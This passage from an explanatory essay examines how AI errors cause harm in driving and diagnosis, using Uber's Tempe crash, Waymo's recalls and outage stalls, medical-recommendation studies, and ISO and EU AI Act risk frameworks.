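| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of its class. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, is to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. When it classified her as "other", it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to estimate any movement, it predicted that she would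 travel along the next lane. Until the last 1.2 seconds, none of its predictions put her directly in the car's path.

Uber's software never classified the woman its test car killed as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber's design did not account for jaywalking. This was a fault in the specification, since people often cross roads outside crosswalks. The fault remained even though Uber's cars had already driven the test route where she was killed about 50,000 times.

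The car did not brake once the danger was clear because of Uber's rules for emergencies. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, but she received no alert. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to act when the software failed to respond to a real hazard.

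If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software braked only if the braking it was permitted could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make a crash less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the woman and traveling at 43 mph. Police estimated that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, it would have stopped in about 68 feet if it had braked without the delay. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would still have hit her, but at about 14 mph. If the software had predicted her path correctly when the radar first detected her, braking at about a quarter of Uber's limit would have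 stopped the car in time.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have performed worse.

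The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limit allows even when it can't avoid a collision.

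### Waymo's three recalls

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator behind the wheel. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the company filed three recalls over situations its cars handled badly. A recall is a formal correction of a defective product, and for software the correction may be an update. Waymo's filings cover school buses (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), flooded lanes (NHTSA report 26E026) and freeway work zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

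| | School buses | Flooded lanes | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Cars drove past stopped buses, September to November 2025 | Water swept away an empty car, April 20, 2026 | 13 entries into closed areas, April and May 2026 |
| Driving systems affected | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Interim restriction | None | Limits based on weather and maps | Limits on freeway driving |
| Software fix | November 5–17, 2025 | In development when Waymo filed | June 16–29, 2026 |
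| Injuries | None | None | None |

In each filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the listed systems had the defect.

### School buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus that was letting students off. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. After a media report of the incident, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

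The cars had typically slowed or stopped for the bus and then set off again too early. Waymo traced this to two parts of its software: an older feature that keeps the cars from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses, and a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, introduced in the August 20, 2025 release. With the new method, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path.

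The software made a wrong prediction, then made a dangerous decision based on it because it prioritized clearing the way over staying put. Waymo's update reversed those priorities. The old feature had not caused this behavior until the prediction method changed, so each part could have seemed harmless when tested separately.

Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the school-bus failures were new, Waymo had earned its earlier record with different software. In that case, he says, the record did not predict how safely the cars would behave around school buses.

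Waymo's explanation probably doesn't account for every incident. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May 2025, three months before the August release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect. But the school district in Austin, Texas, alone knew of 20 incidents by December 5, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The citation for the 20th came after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

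In one especially dangerous incident in Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to a district letter described in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that Waymo declined without explaining why. Koopman points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

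Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, but his statement gave no figures. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate was that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

Two months after the update, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was a clear day and the road was dry. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

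An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car contacted *remote assistance*, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

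The car correctly stopped, and then a person gave it wrong information. This was still a failure of Waymo's system, because remote assistance is part of the complete driving service the company offers. Waymo also designed the procedure that let one mistaken answer release the car. Waymo could have required a second check before a car acted on a "no", since a wrong "yes" would only have delayed an empty car by a minute or so, while the wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus. The November update could not have prevented this incident, because the car did not leave to get out of another vehicle's way.

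The NTSB has not explained the worker's answer. It is investigating this incident together with others in Austin, including one that involved a bus on a special-needs route two days later.

### Did the update work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has corrected the defect. Most of the school-bus incidents it identified in its earlier investigation had happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

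Both statements can be true. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and incidents could accumulate for almost a year afterwards, so most of them could fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped. Waymo's record since March also suggests that the rate fell. The defect had led to 12 citations in about seven weeks, and at that rate Waymo would have received dozens more between March and November, even allowing for the summer vacation.

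Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because a violation has to be recorded first. Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, but in Atlanta, according to Koopman, reports depend on observers who happen to see a violation. Most likely, the update removed one cause, other causes remained through the winter, and the incidents then became rarer. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the incidents after the update.

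### Flooded lanes

Floodwater swept away a self-driving car in San Antonio on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car had detected the water but only slowed down, so the failure was in deciding when to stop. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless as a taxi. The software therefore has to judge how deep the water is, mostly from a view of its surface.

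Floodwater carried an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another Waymo car in the city, according to the station's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). Waymo's subsequent recall covers driving systems dating back to March 2022, so the cars may have had this weakness in handling floodwater for four years before a flood was deep enough to reveal it.

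Waymo's interim restriction was meant to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It failed a month later, on May 20, when heavy rain and blocked storm drains flooded streets across Atlanta and an empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flood warning, watch or advisory, and that none of the company's own triggers had taken effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

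The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for a local newspaper, was riding in another Waymo car that day and got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church parking lot, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge after taking the right lane, where the water was deeper, while traffic moved more easily through the left lane. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours.

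Her account suggests several different failures. In the parking lot, the car apparently detected a reason to stop but stopped in a bad place. On the second occasion it did not slow down, so, unlike the car in San Antonio, it may not have detected the water. This is one passenger's description, without the car's data, and Waymo told the newspaper that only one vehicle in Atlanta had needed recovery.

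The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a broken water main. Waymo did not answer. Limits based on weather forecasts could not keep cars out of such a flood, so the cars will eventually have to recognize deep water and stop for it. Waymo suspended service in six cities after the storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

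### Freeway work zones

Waymo's cars drove into closed parts of freeways at least 13 times. Six cases were in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. In those cases, the cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones separating a closed lane from the one beside it. The true number may be higher, since Waymo also mentions "other events" in its filing without saying how many there were.

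Waymo said the software in the Bay Area cases may have either failed to recognize the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second possibility is a failure of decision, like the school-bus defect. In both, the software puts a usually sensible rule, such as moving away from a hazard or clearing the way for a bus, ahead of a more important one. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes how a car could continue at speed once inside a work zone. No collisions or injuries followed, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

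After the Phoenix cases, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures that included better awareness of closures. Those measures did not prevent the seven cases in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on May 21 announced a pause in freeway service in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. Service on ordinary streets continued.

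Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and returning cars to freeways on June 25. The update improves recognition of work zones and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows a car down when the software detects a possible work zone. This is a useful safeguard because if the software misses the cones but detects something unusual further on, the car will at least be going slower when it reaches a worker or a truck.

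### The same mistake in every car

Waymo's recalls show a pattern of shared failures. The company's cars all run much the same software, so when it handles a kind of scene badly, every car that meets such a scene may fail. Human drivers vary more. Suppose 1 in 100 drivers would misread a certain lane closure and drive in. If seven drivers arrive independently, the chance that all seven drive in is 1 in 100 trillion. For seven cars with identical software and nearly identical views of the closure, the chance that all seven drive in could be close to the chance that one does. Both groups might make the same number of errors on average, but the software's errors would come in clusters, as they did in the Bay Area.

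Waymo discovered all three defects from cars already in service. It had found defects this way before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns Waymo cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes the work-zone recall as the company's sixth. Shared software also has an advantage, because one update can correct every car, and the school-bus update reached the whole fleet in 12 days.

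Waymo first responded to floods and work zones by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars drive. How well this works depends on whether the company can predict where the danger will occur. Cars can avoid every freeway work zone by staying off freeways. Flash floods are much harder to predict, as Atlanta showed. School buses run at known hours and would have been fairly easy to avoid, but Waymo did not restrict its service for them.

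Restrictions also make robotaxis less useful. If the cars could not run during school hours or on freeways, some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR, so a broad restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. That argument is weaker against a narrow restriction, such as requiring the cars to avoid streets where a school bus is stopping. None of the recalls followed an injury, but the cars do sometimes hurt people. In January 2026, one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing what Waymo described to NHTSA as minor injuries.

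### When stopping is the failure

Restrictions on where self-driving cars operate help them avoid dangerous situations. A car that meets one anyway is supposed to stop, though a stationary car can also do harm. Waymo's system is classed as Level 4, which means that within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), it must handle its own failures and come to a safe stop without a human driver.

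On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many of its traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the street for an answer.

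A small rise in demand can cause a backlog like this. In an invented example, 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 35 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another seven and a half minutes. In a real city, the stopped cars also block traffic, including other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of Waymo's cars were blocking one another, and that this is hard to untangle if the company treats each car separately instead of as part of a fleet.

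Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area and that they stalled 1,593 times for more than two minutes each, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In 96% of these stalls, the car eventually drove on. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing on the outage.

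One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Firefighters had to spend time moving a third at the substation fire that had caused the outage. A stalled car also held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

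The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that these records are incomplete, because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. The suspension kept cars from taking new passengers but did not move the cars that were already stuck.

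A test of one car at one dark intersection would probably have counted a short stop as a success, because asking for help is safer than guessing. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed help from the same group of people. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and said they had worked well in smaller outages. At the hearing, the company apologized but declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car. The city would need that figure, among others, to judge whether the failure could happen again.

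Waymo's solution is to send its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote workers, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions. Losing those checks may matter less than it seems, since a car drove past a school bus because of a remote worker's answer three weeks after the outage.

Semafor reported that at least a hundred robotaxis belonging to Baidu, a Chinese technology company, also stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). A car that stops short of deep water avoids the failure in San Antonio, but it can still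 block an ambulance if it stops in a traffic lane.

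## Why the same error rate does more harm in some uses

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may inconvenience nobody or may hold up an ambulance, but either stop counts as one failure. To compare uses, people need to know what the failures lead to as well as how often they happen.

### Expected harm

*Expected harm* is the average amount of harm to expect from a system over some period:

expected harm = uses × error rate × chance the error is not caught × severity

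An error counts as caught if a person or another part of the system corrects it before it does damage. The table applies the formula to three systems with the same error rate, using invented numbers. Severity is the average number of hours of healthy life lost per uncaught error. A "use" of the driving system is one encounter with a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping off the curb.

| | Film recommender | Scan reader | Driving system |
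|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance the error is not caught | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Severity (hours) | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm (hours) | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

Each system makes 10,000 errors. Half the viewers who get a bad film recommendation give up on the film within minutes, and the rest lose an hour. Doctors catch nine in ten of the scan reader's errors, but it still does 200 times as much harm as the recommender, because a patient loses about six weeks of healthy life, on average, to each uncaught error. To do as little harm as the recommender, the scan reader could make only one error in 20,000 scans. The driving system's uncaught errors are the most severe, but the car or another road user corrects 99% of its errors in time. If they corrected only 97%, the driving system would do more harm than the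 scan reader.

Multiplying averages like this assumes that people catch severe errors as often as mild ones. Suppose only 100 of the scan reader's 10,000 errors are serious, each causing 100,000 hours of harm, and the rest cause almost none. The average is still 1,000 hours per error. But if doctors miss half of the serious errors, the expected harm is 5 million hours, five times the figure in the table, even if they catch 90% of errors overall.

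### Separate costs for false negatives and false positives

An error rate also combines two kinds of error that can differ greatly in severity. In another invented example, 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. One program misses 50 sick people and wrongly flags 50 healthy ones. A second program misses 5 sick people and wrongly flags 95 healthy ones. Both have an error rate of 1%. If a missed case does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the first program does 5,050 units of harm and the second does 595.

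The same two costs determine when to act on an uncertain result. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FN the cost of failing to treat a sick patient, and C_FP the cost of treating a healthy one. Both costs are measured against the right decision for that patient, so right decisions cost nothing. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Not treating has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating is better when

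p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, a doctor should act when the probability of disease is above 50%. If a missed case is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the doctor should act even if most of the patients treated turn out to be healthy. Two hospitals that weigh these errors differently can therefore be right to set different thresholds for the same software.

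The rule works only if p is accurate. In the earlier sepsis example, a model estimated a risk of 30% when the true risk was 49%. A hospital with a threshold of 40% would wrongly decide not to act.

The harm from a false negative, C_FN, also depends on whether someone else might catch the error. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking made sense only if the operator would catch most real hazards, but before the Tempe crash the operator was looking at her phone.

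False positives also do harm. *Are All Those Routine Tests Really Needed?*, in Physician's Weekly, describes a study of check-ups in Ontario, Canada, in people at low risk of heart disease. Among patients who had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick and painless test of the heart's rhythm, about 5.5 more per 100 had a heart ultrasound within 90 days, and 4.5 more per 100 had a stress test, than among similar patients who did not have an ECG. Some doctors may already have had a reason to worry about the patients they tested, so the ECG may not explain the whole difference.

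Acting needlessly is sometimes dangerous. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three chatbots with a team of specialists on unruptured aneurysms, weak spots in the arteries of the brain. ChatGPT recommended intervention more readily than the specialists with all four styles of prompt, and Gemini did so with one. Claude did not lean toward or against intervention. A needless procedure on a brain artery can cause a stroke, so the threshold for recommending one should be far higher than the threshold for ordering an ECG.

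### Six models and unnecessary care

A 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* measured both kinds of error. Researchers from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organization, and Ben-Gurion University of the Negev tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They based their written cases on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments of little value. For each recommendation, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*, they wrote ten cases in which a doctor should not order the test or treatment and five in which it was justified. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may.

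Each model answered every case three times, which gave 4,050 answers. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reported that the models recommended 5.4% of the unnecessary interventions (about 146 of 2,700 answers) and advised against 0.6% of the necessary ones (about 8 of 1,350).

Of the 146 unnecessary recommendations, 128 came from two topics. The models recommended an ECG for low-risk patients in 51 of 180 answers (28.3%) and an ultrasound of a small thyroid nodule in 77 of 180 (42.8%). On the other 13 topics, the rate was about 0.8%.

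Some of these "errors" were defensible, because doctors disagree about both topics. Two American medical associations give conflicting advice on small thyroid nodules, and most of the ECG recommendations were for patients who had reported palpitations, which can be a good reason for an ECG. On the same disputed cases, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time.

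Which kind of error did more harm depends not only on the two percentages but also on how bad each error is and how many patients need the intervention. If half of patients need it, the unnecessary interventions do more total harm unless wrongly withholding one is more than nine times as bad. If only one in ten needs it, withholding would have to be more than 81 times as bad. Withholding is probably not that much worse when a patient with a cold asks for antibiotics, but it could be when a patient may have cancer, and the decision rule then requires recommending some unnecessary scans.

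The 0.6% is less certain than 1,350 answers might suggest, because the answers cover only 75 cases and the models seldom changed them when asked again, according to ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*. The researchers wrote the questions in neutral language from a doctor's point of view, so the study did not test how the models respond to a worried patient who insists on a scan. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* reported that another AI system graded the answers before doctors checked them.

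A test with real cases found that omitting necessary care was a more serious problem than recommending harmful care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 31 models on 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians had rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. The best model made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Omissions made up half of all the harmful errors but 77% of the severe ones, so a simple count of errors would have made omissions and harmful recommendations look equally important.

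The two results are compatible. Each of the *Annals* cases depended on a single decision, while Wu and colleagues' models had to write a whole plan, so they had many more chances to leave something out. A plan can also include unnecessary orders and still omit the most important test. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study of 20 models whose plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Prompting the models to save money reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included orders that the physician had omitted, so part of the extra spending was probably worthwhile.

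### Safety-critical uses and others

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) divides applications of machine learning into two types. In Type A, predictions support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives, such as medical diagnoses, loan approvals and prison sentences. Type B applications operate at large scale with small consequences, as when a streaming service decides how much to compress a video. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extends the analysis to physical systems, including self-driving cars.

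Type A is broader than what most engineers call "safety-critical" because it includes loan decisions, and a refused loan doesn't directly kill or injure anyone. Varshney calls an unwanted outcome a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so a missed cancer counts as a harm but a blurry video doesn't.

Varshney also argues that people know less about the errors in Type A uses. A news website can try out a new ranking on millions of readers and measure the average result. A hospital may use a model on relatively few patients, who may differ from those in the training data. The model's error rate is therefore uncertain, and so is any calculation of expected harm based on it. Varshney defines safety as reducing both expected harm and this uncertainty. The difference in scale has narrowed since 2016, now that robotaxis drive millions of miles a week and hundreds of hospitals use the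 same sepsis model. But even that much driving provides little evidence about the rarest road scenes.

### The argument that failures matter more in diagnosis and driving

The case for treating failures in diagnosis and driving as more serious than failures in most other uses has four premises:

1. The harm can be death or serious injury.
2. People often cannot undo it.
3. It falls on people who did not choose the risk.
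4. One flaw repeats in every copy of the system.

If these claims are true, the same error rate does more harm in diagnosis and driving than in most other uses, and is harder to justify. Using AI in either field can still be justified, because people make errors there too, and withholding a system that performs better than they do also leads to deaths.

### Death and serious injury

Many medical and driving errors are trivial. A scan reader may measure a harmless cyst slightly wrong, and a robotaxi may wait too long at a stop sign. Across the 100 cases in Wu and colleagues' study, each model made between 104 and 254 mildly harmful errors and between 12 and 40 severely harmful ones.

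But a few severe errors can account for most of the harm. At either end of those ranges, the severe errors do more total harm than the mild ones if each severe error is more than about nine times as bad as a mild one. Developers also can't always know in advance which errors will be trivial. For example, a car that misjudges the depth of water will usually just drive through a puddle, but occasionally the water will be dangerously deep.

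A harder objection, and a correct one, is that small harms to many people, or a wrongly refused benefit, can outweigh rare injuries. Suppose a benefits system handles a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. If one in a hundred of those refusals makes a household homeless, 100 households lose their homes. That could easily be worse than a robotaxi service that injures three people a year. Losing income or a home can ruin a life, which is why Varshney puts loans and sentencing in the same class as diagnosis. The premise therefore supports the claim that errors matter more in diagnosis and driving than in most other uses, but not that they matter more than in all of them.

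Adding up lost hours can also make many very small harms look as bad as fewer serious ones. With the invented numbers above, viewers would lose a million hours to a film recommender that made 200 million recommendations, as many hours as patients lose to the scan reader. Few people would consider a million hours of dull films as bad as 1,000 patients losing an average of six weeks of healthy life. Varshney's threshold avoids this result because it doesn't count a dull film as a harm. But it also means that no number of harms just below the threshold can matter, which seems wrong too. The threshold is better suited to deciding which systems need safety engineering than to measuring their total harm.

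Varshney and Alemzadeh also exclude harm that is delayed and "only hypothetical", such as a lower quality of life for someone who saw an ad for a worse-paid job. Delay alone is a poor reason to exclude a harm. Blindness from untreated diabetic eye disease is a harm even though it can take years to develop. The job ad should count for less because seeing it is unlikely to have changed anyone's life.

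### Harm that people cannot undo

The formula should not include a separate factor for permanence, because severity already covers it. Death is so bad partly because it is permanent, so an extra factor would count permanence twice and inflate the total.

Harm that can't be undone also limits how developers can learn. A streaming service can test a new ranking on 1% of its viewers for a week and switch back if they watch less. A hospital can't leave patients with sepsis untreated to see whether its alert threshold is too high. Developers of medical and driving systems therefore have to find more of the flaws before release, when the evidence is weaker.

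Errors in diagnosis and driving also differ in how much time people have to correct them. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a "reject option", in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. This suits a scan that can wait an hour. When a system must respond within milliseconds, they consider only automatic responses practical, such as a switch that stops the machine safely.

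### People who did not choose the risk

Patients can consent to the use of AI, and passengers choose to get into a robotaxi. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that clinicians disclose when a language model contributes materially to diagnosis or treatment, and respect a patient's refusal where this is safe and feasible. If hospitals did this, the claim that people are exposed to AI errors without their consent would largely no longer apply to diagnosis.

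In practice, few patients have such a choice. Epic's sepsis model runs in the background, and someone who arrives at an emergency department with a high fever cannot realistically compare software. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* also accepts that a hospital need not maintain a complete alternative without AI. A patient who agrees to a tool because of its advertised accuracy has not agreed to the much lower accuracy it may have at their hospital.

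The premise is stronger for driving, because a passenger who chooses to ride can't accept the risk on behalf of people outside the car. Neither the woman who died during Uber's tests in Tempe nor the children getting off the school bus in Atlanta had agreed to that risk.

Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, so their lack of consent can't show that AI drivers are worse than human ones. But it does distinguish driving from recommending films, where the person who risks a bad recommendation chose to use the service. How much imposed risk people accept also varies. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year but only tens of deaths in commercial aircraft, and conclude that acceptable safety is partly subjective.

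### One flaw in every copy

A flaw shared by every copy of a system can cause harm wherever the system is used, but a single update can remove it from all of them, whereas nobody could retrain every human driver at once. Copies of a film recommender share flaws too, so this alone doesn't set diagnosis or driving apart. Repetition multiplies the harm a flaw does, so repetition matters most when each error does severe harm.

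An update helps more the sooner someone notices the flaw. In an invented example, a flaw injures one person per 10 million miles, and a fleet drives 20 million miles a month. The company recognizes the flaw after three injuries and takes two months to fix it. About four more people are injured during the repair, for a total of about seven. A fleet ten times larger would reach three injuries sooner, but about 40 more people would be injured during the repair, for a total of about 43. If the company stopped its cars as soon as it recognized the flaw, the total would be about three for either fleet. For a large fleet, suspending the service quickly can therefore prevent more injuries than updating it quickly.

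Diagnostic errors are usually harder to notice than car crashes. If a program misses one kind of tumor, each hospital may see only a few of the missed cases, months later, and blame bad luck. Hundreds of patients could be harmed before anyone sees a pattern, even if the program can then be fixed quickly.

Shared flaws also weaken second opinions. If two independent readers each miss 10% of cancers, both will miss the same cancer about 1% of the time. Two copies of a program with the same miss rate will both miss a cancer 10% of the time if they always give the same answer. Wu and colleagues had additional models review and revise a first model's advice. Teams drawn from different models and companies generally got better safety scores than three copies of one model.

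### Should the sector or the use draw the line?

Regulators could apply strict rules to everything in medicine and transport, or they could judge each use separately. Regulating by sector is simple, and companies can't easily avoid it by redescribing their products. But it treats a program that books hospital appointments like one that detects sepsis, and a car's music player like its brakes. It could also miss dangerous uses in other sectors. Varshney put speech transcription in Type B, which is reasonable for video captions, but if a doctor uses the same software to dictate drug doses, a misheard number could kill a patient.

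International standards for medical devices and cars set out detailed ways to classify risks. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. Manufacturers list the situations in which a device could hurt someone, estimate both quantities for each, and compare the result with their own limits on acceptable risk. If they can't estimate the probability, which is common for software, they evaluate the possible consequences instead.

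ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each possible malfunction in each driving situation on three scales. *Severity* runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3). *Exposure* is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, up to E4 for common situations. *Controllability* is how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm, from C0 for easy to C3 for difficult or impossible. Together the ratings give a class from A to D, and D requires the strictest development and testing. A malfunction such as a frozen music player needs no safety class. A complete loss of braking at speed could be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives D, and lowering any one of those ratings by a step would give C.

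These scales resemble the expected-harm formula. Exposure corresponds roughly to the number of uses, and controllability to the chance that someone catches the error. The scales omit the error rate because engineers assign the class first and then use it to decide how hard they must work to make the malfunction rare. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so many malfunctions are harder to control and belong in a higher class than they would in an ordinary car.

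ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, however, and many AI systems fail while working as designed. Uber's software in Tempe was running as its developers had designed it when it predicted the woman's path badly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

The EU AI Act classifies whole systems by sector and purpose. An AI system is *high-risk* if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. This includes many medical devices. Systems used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, access to essential services and the triage of emergency patients, are also high-risk unless they qualify for an exception. Companies don't have to calculate expected harm to find out whether their system is high-risk.

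| | ISO 14971 | ISO 26262 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Each hazardous situation | Each malfunction in a driving situation | The whole AI system |
| Basis | Probability and severity | Severity, exposure and controllability | Type of product or listed purpose |
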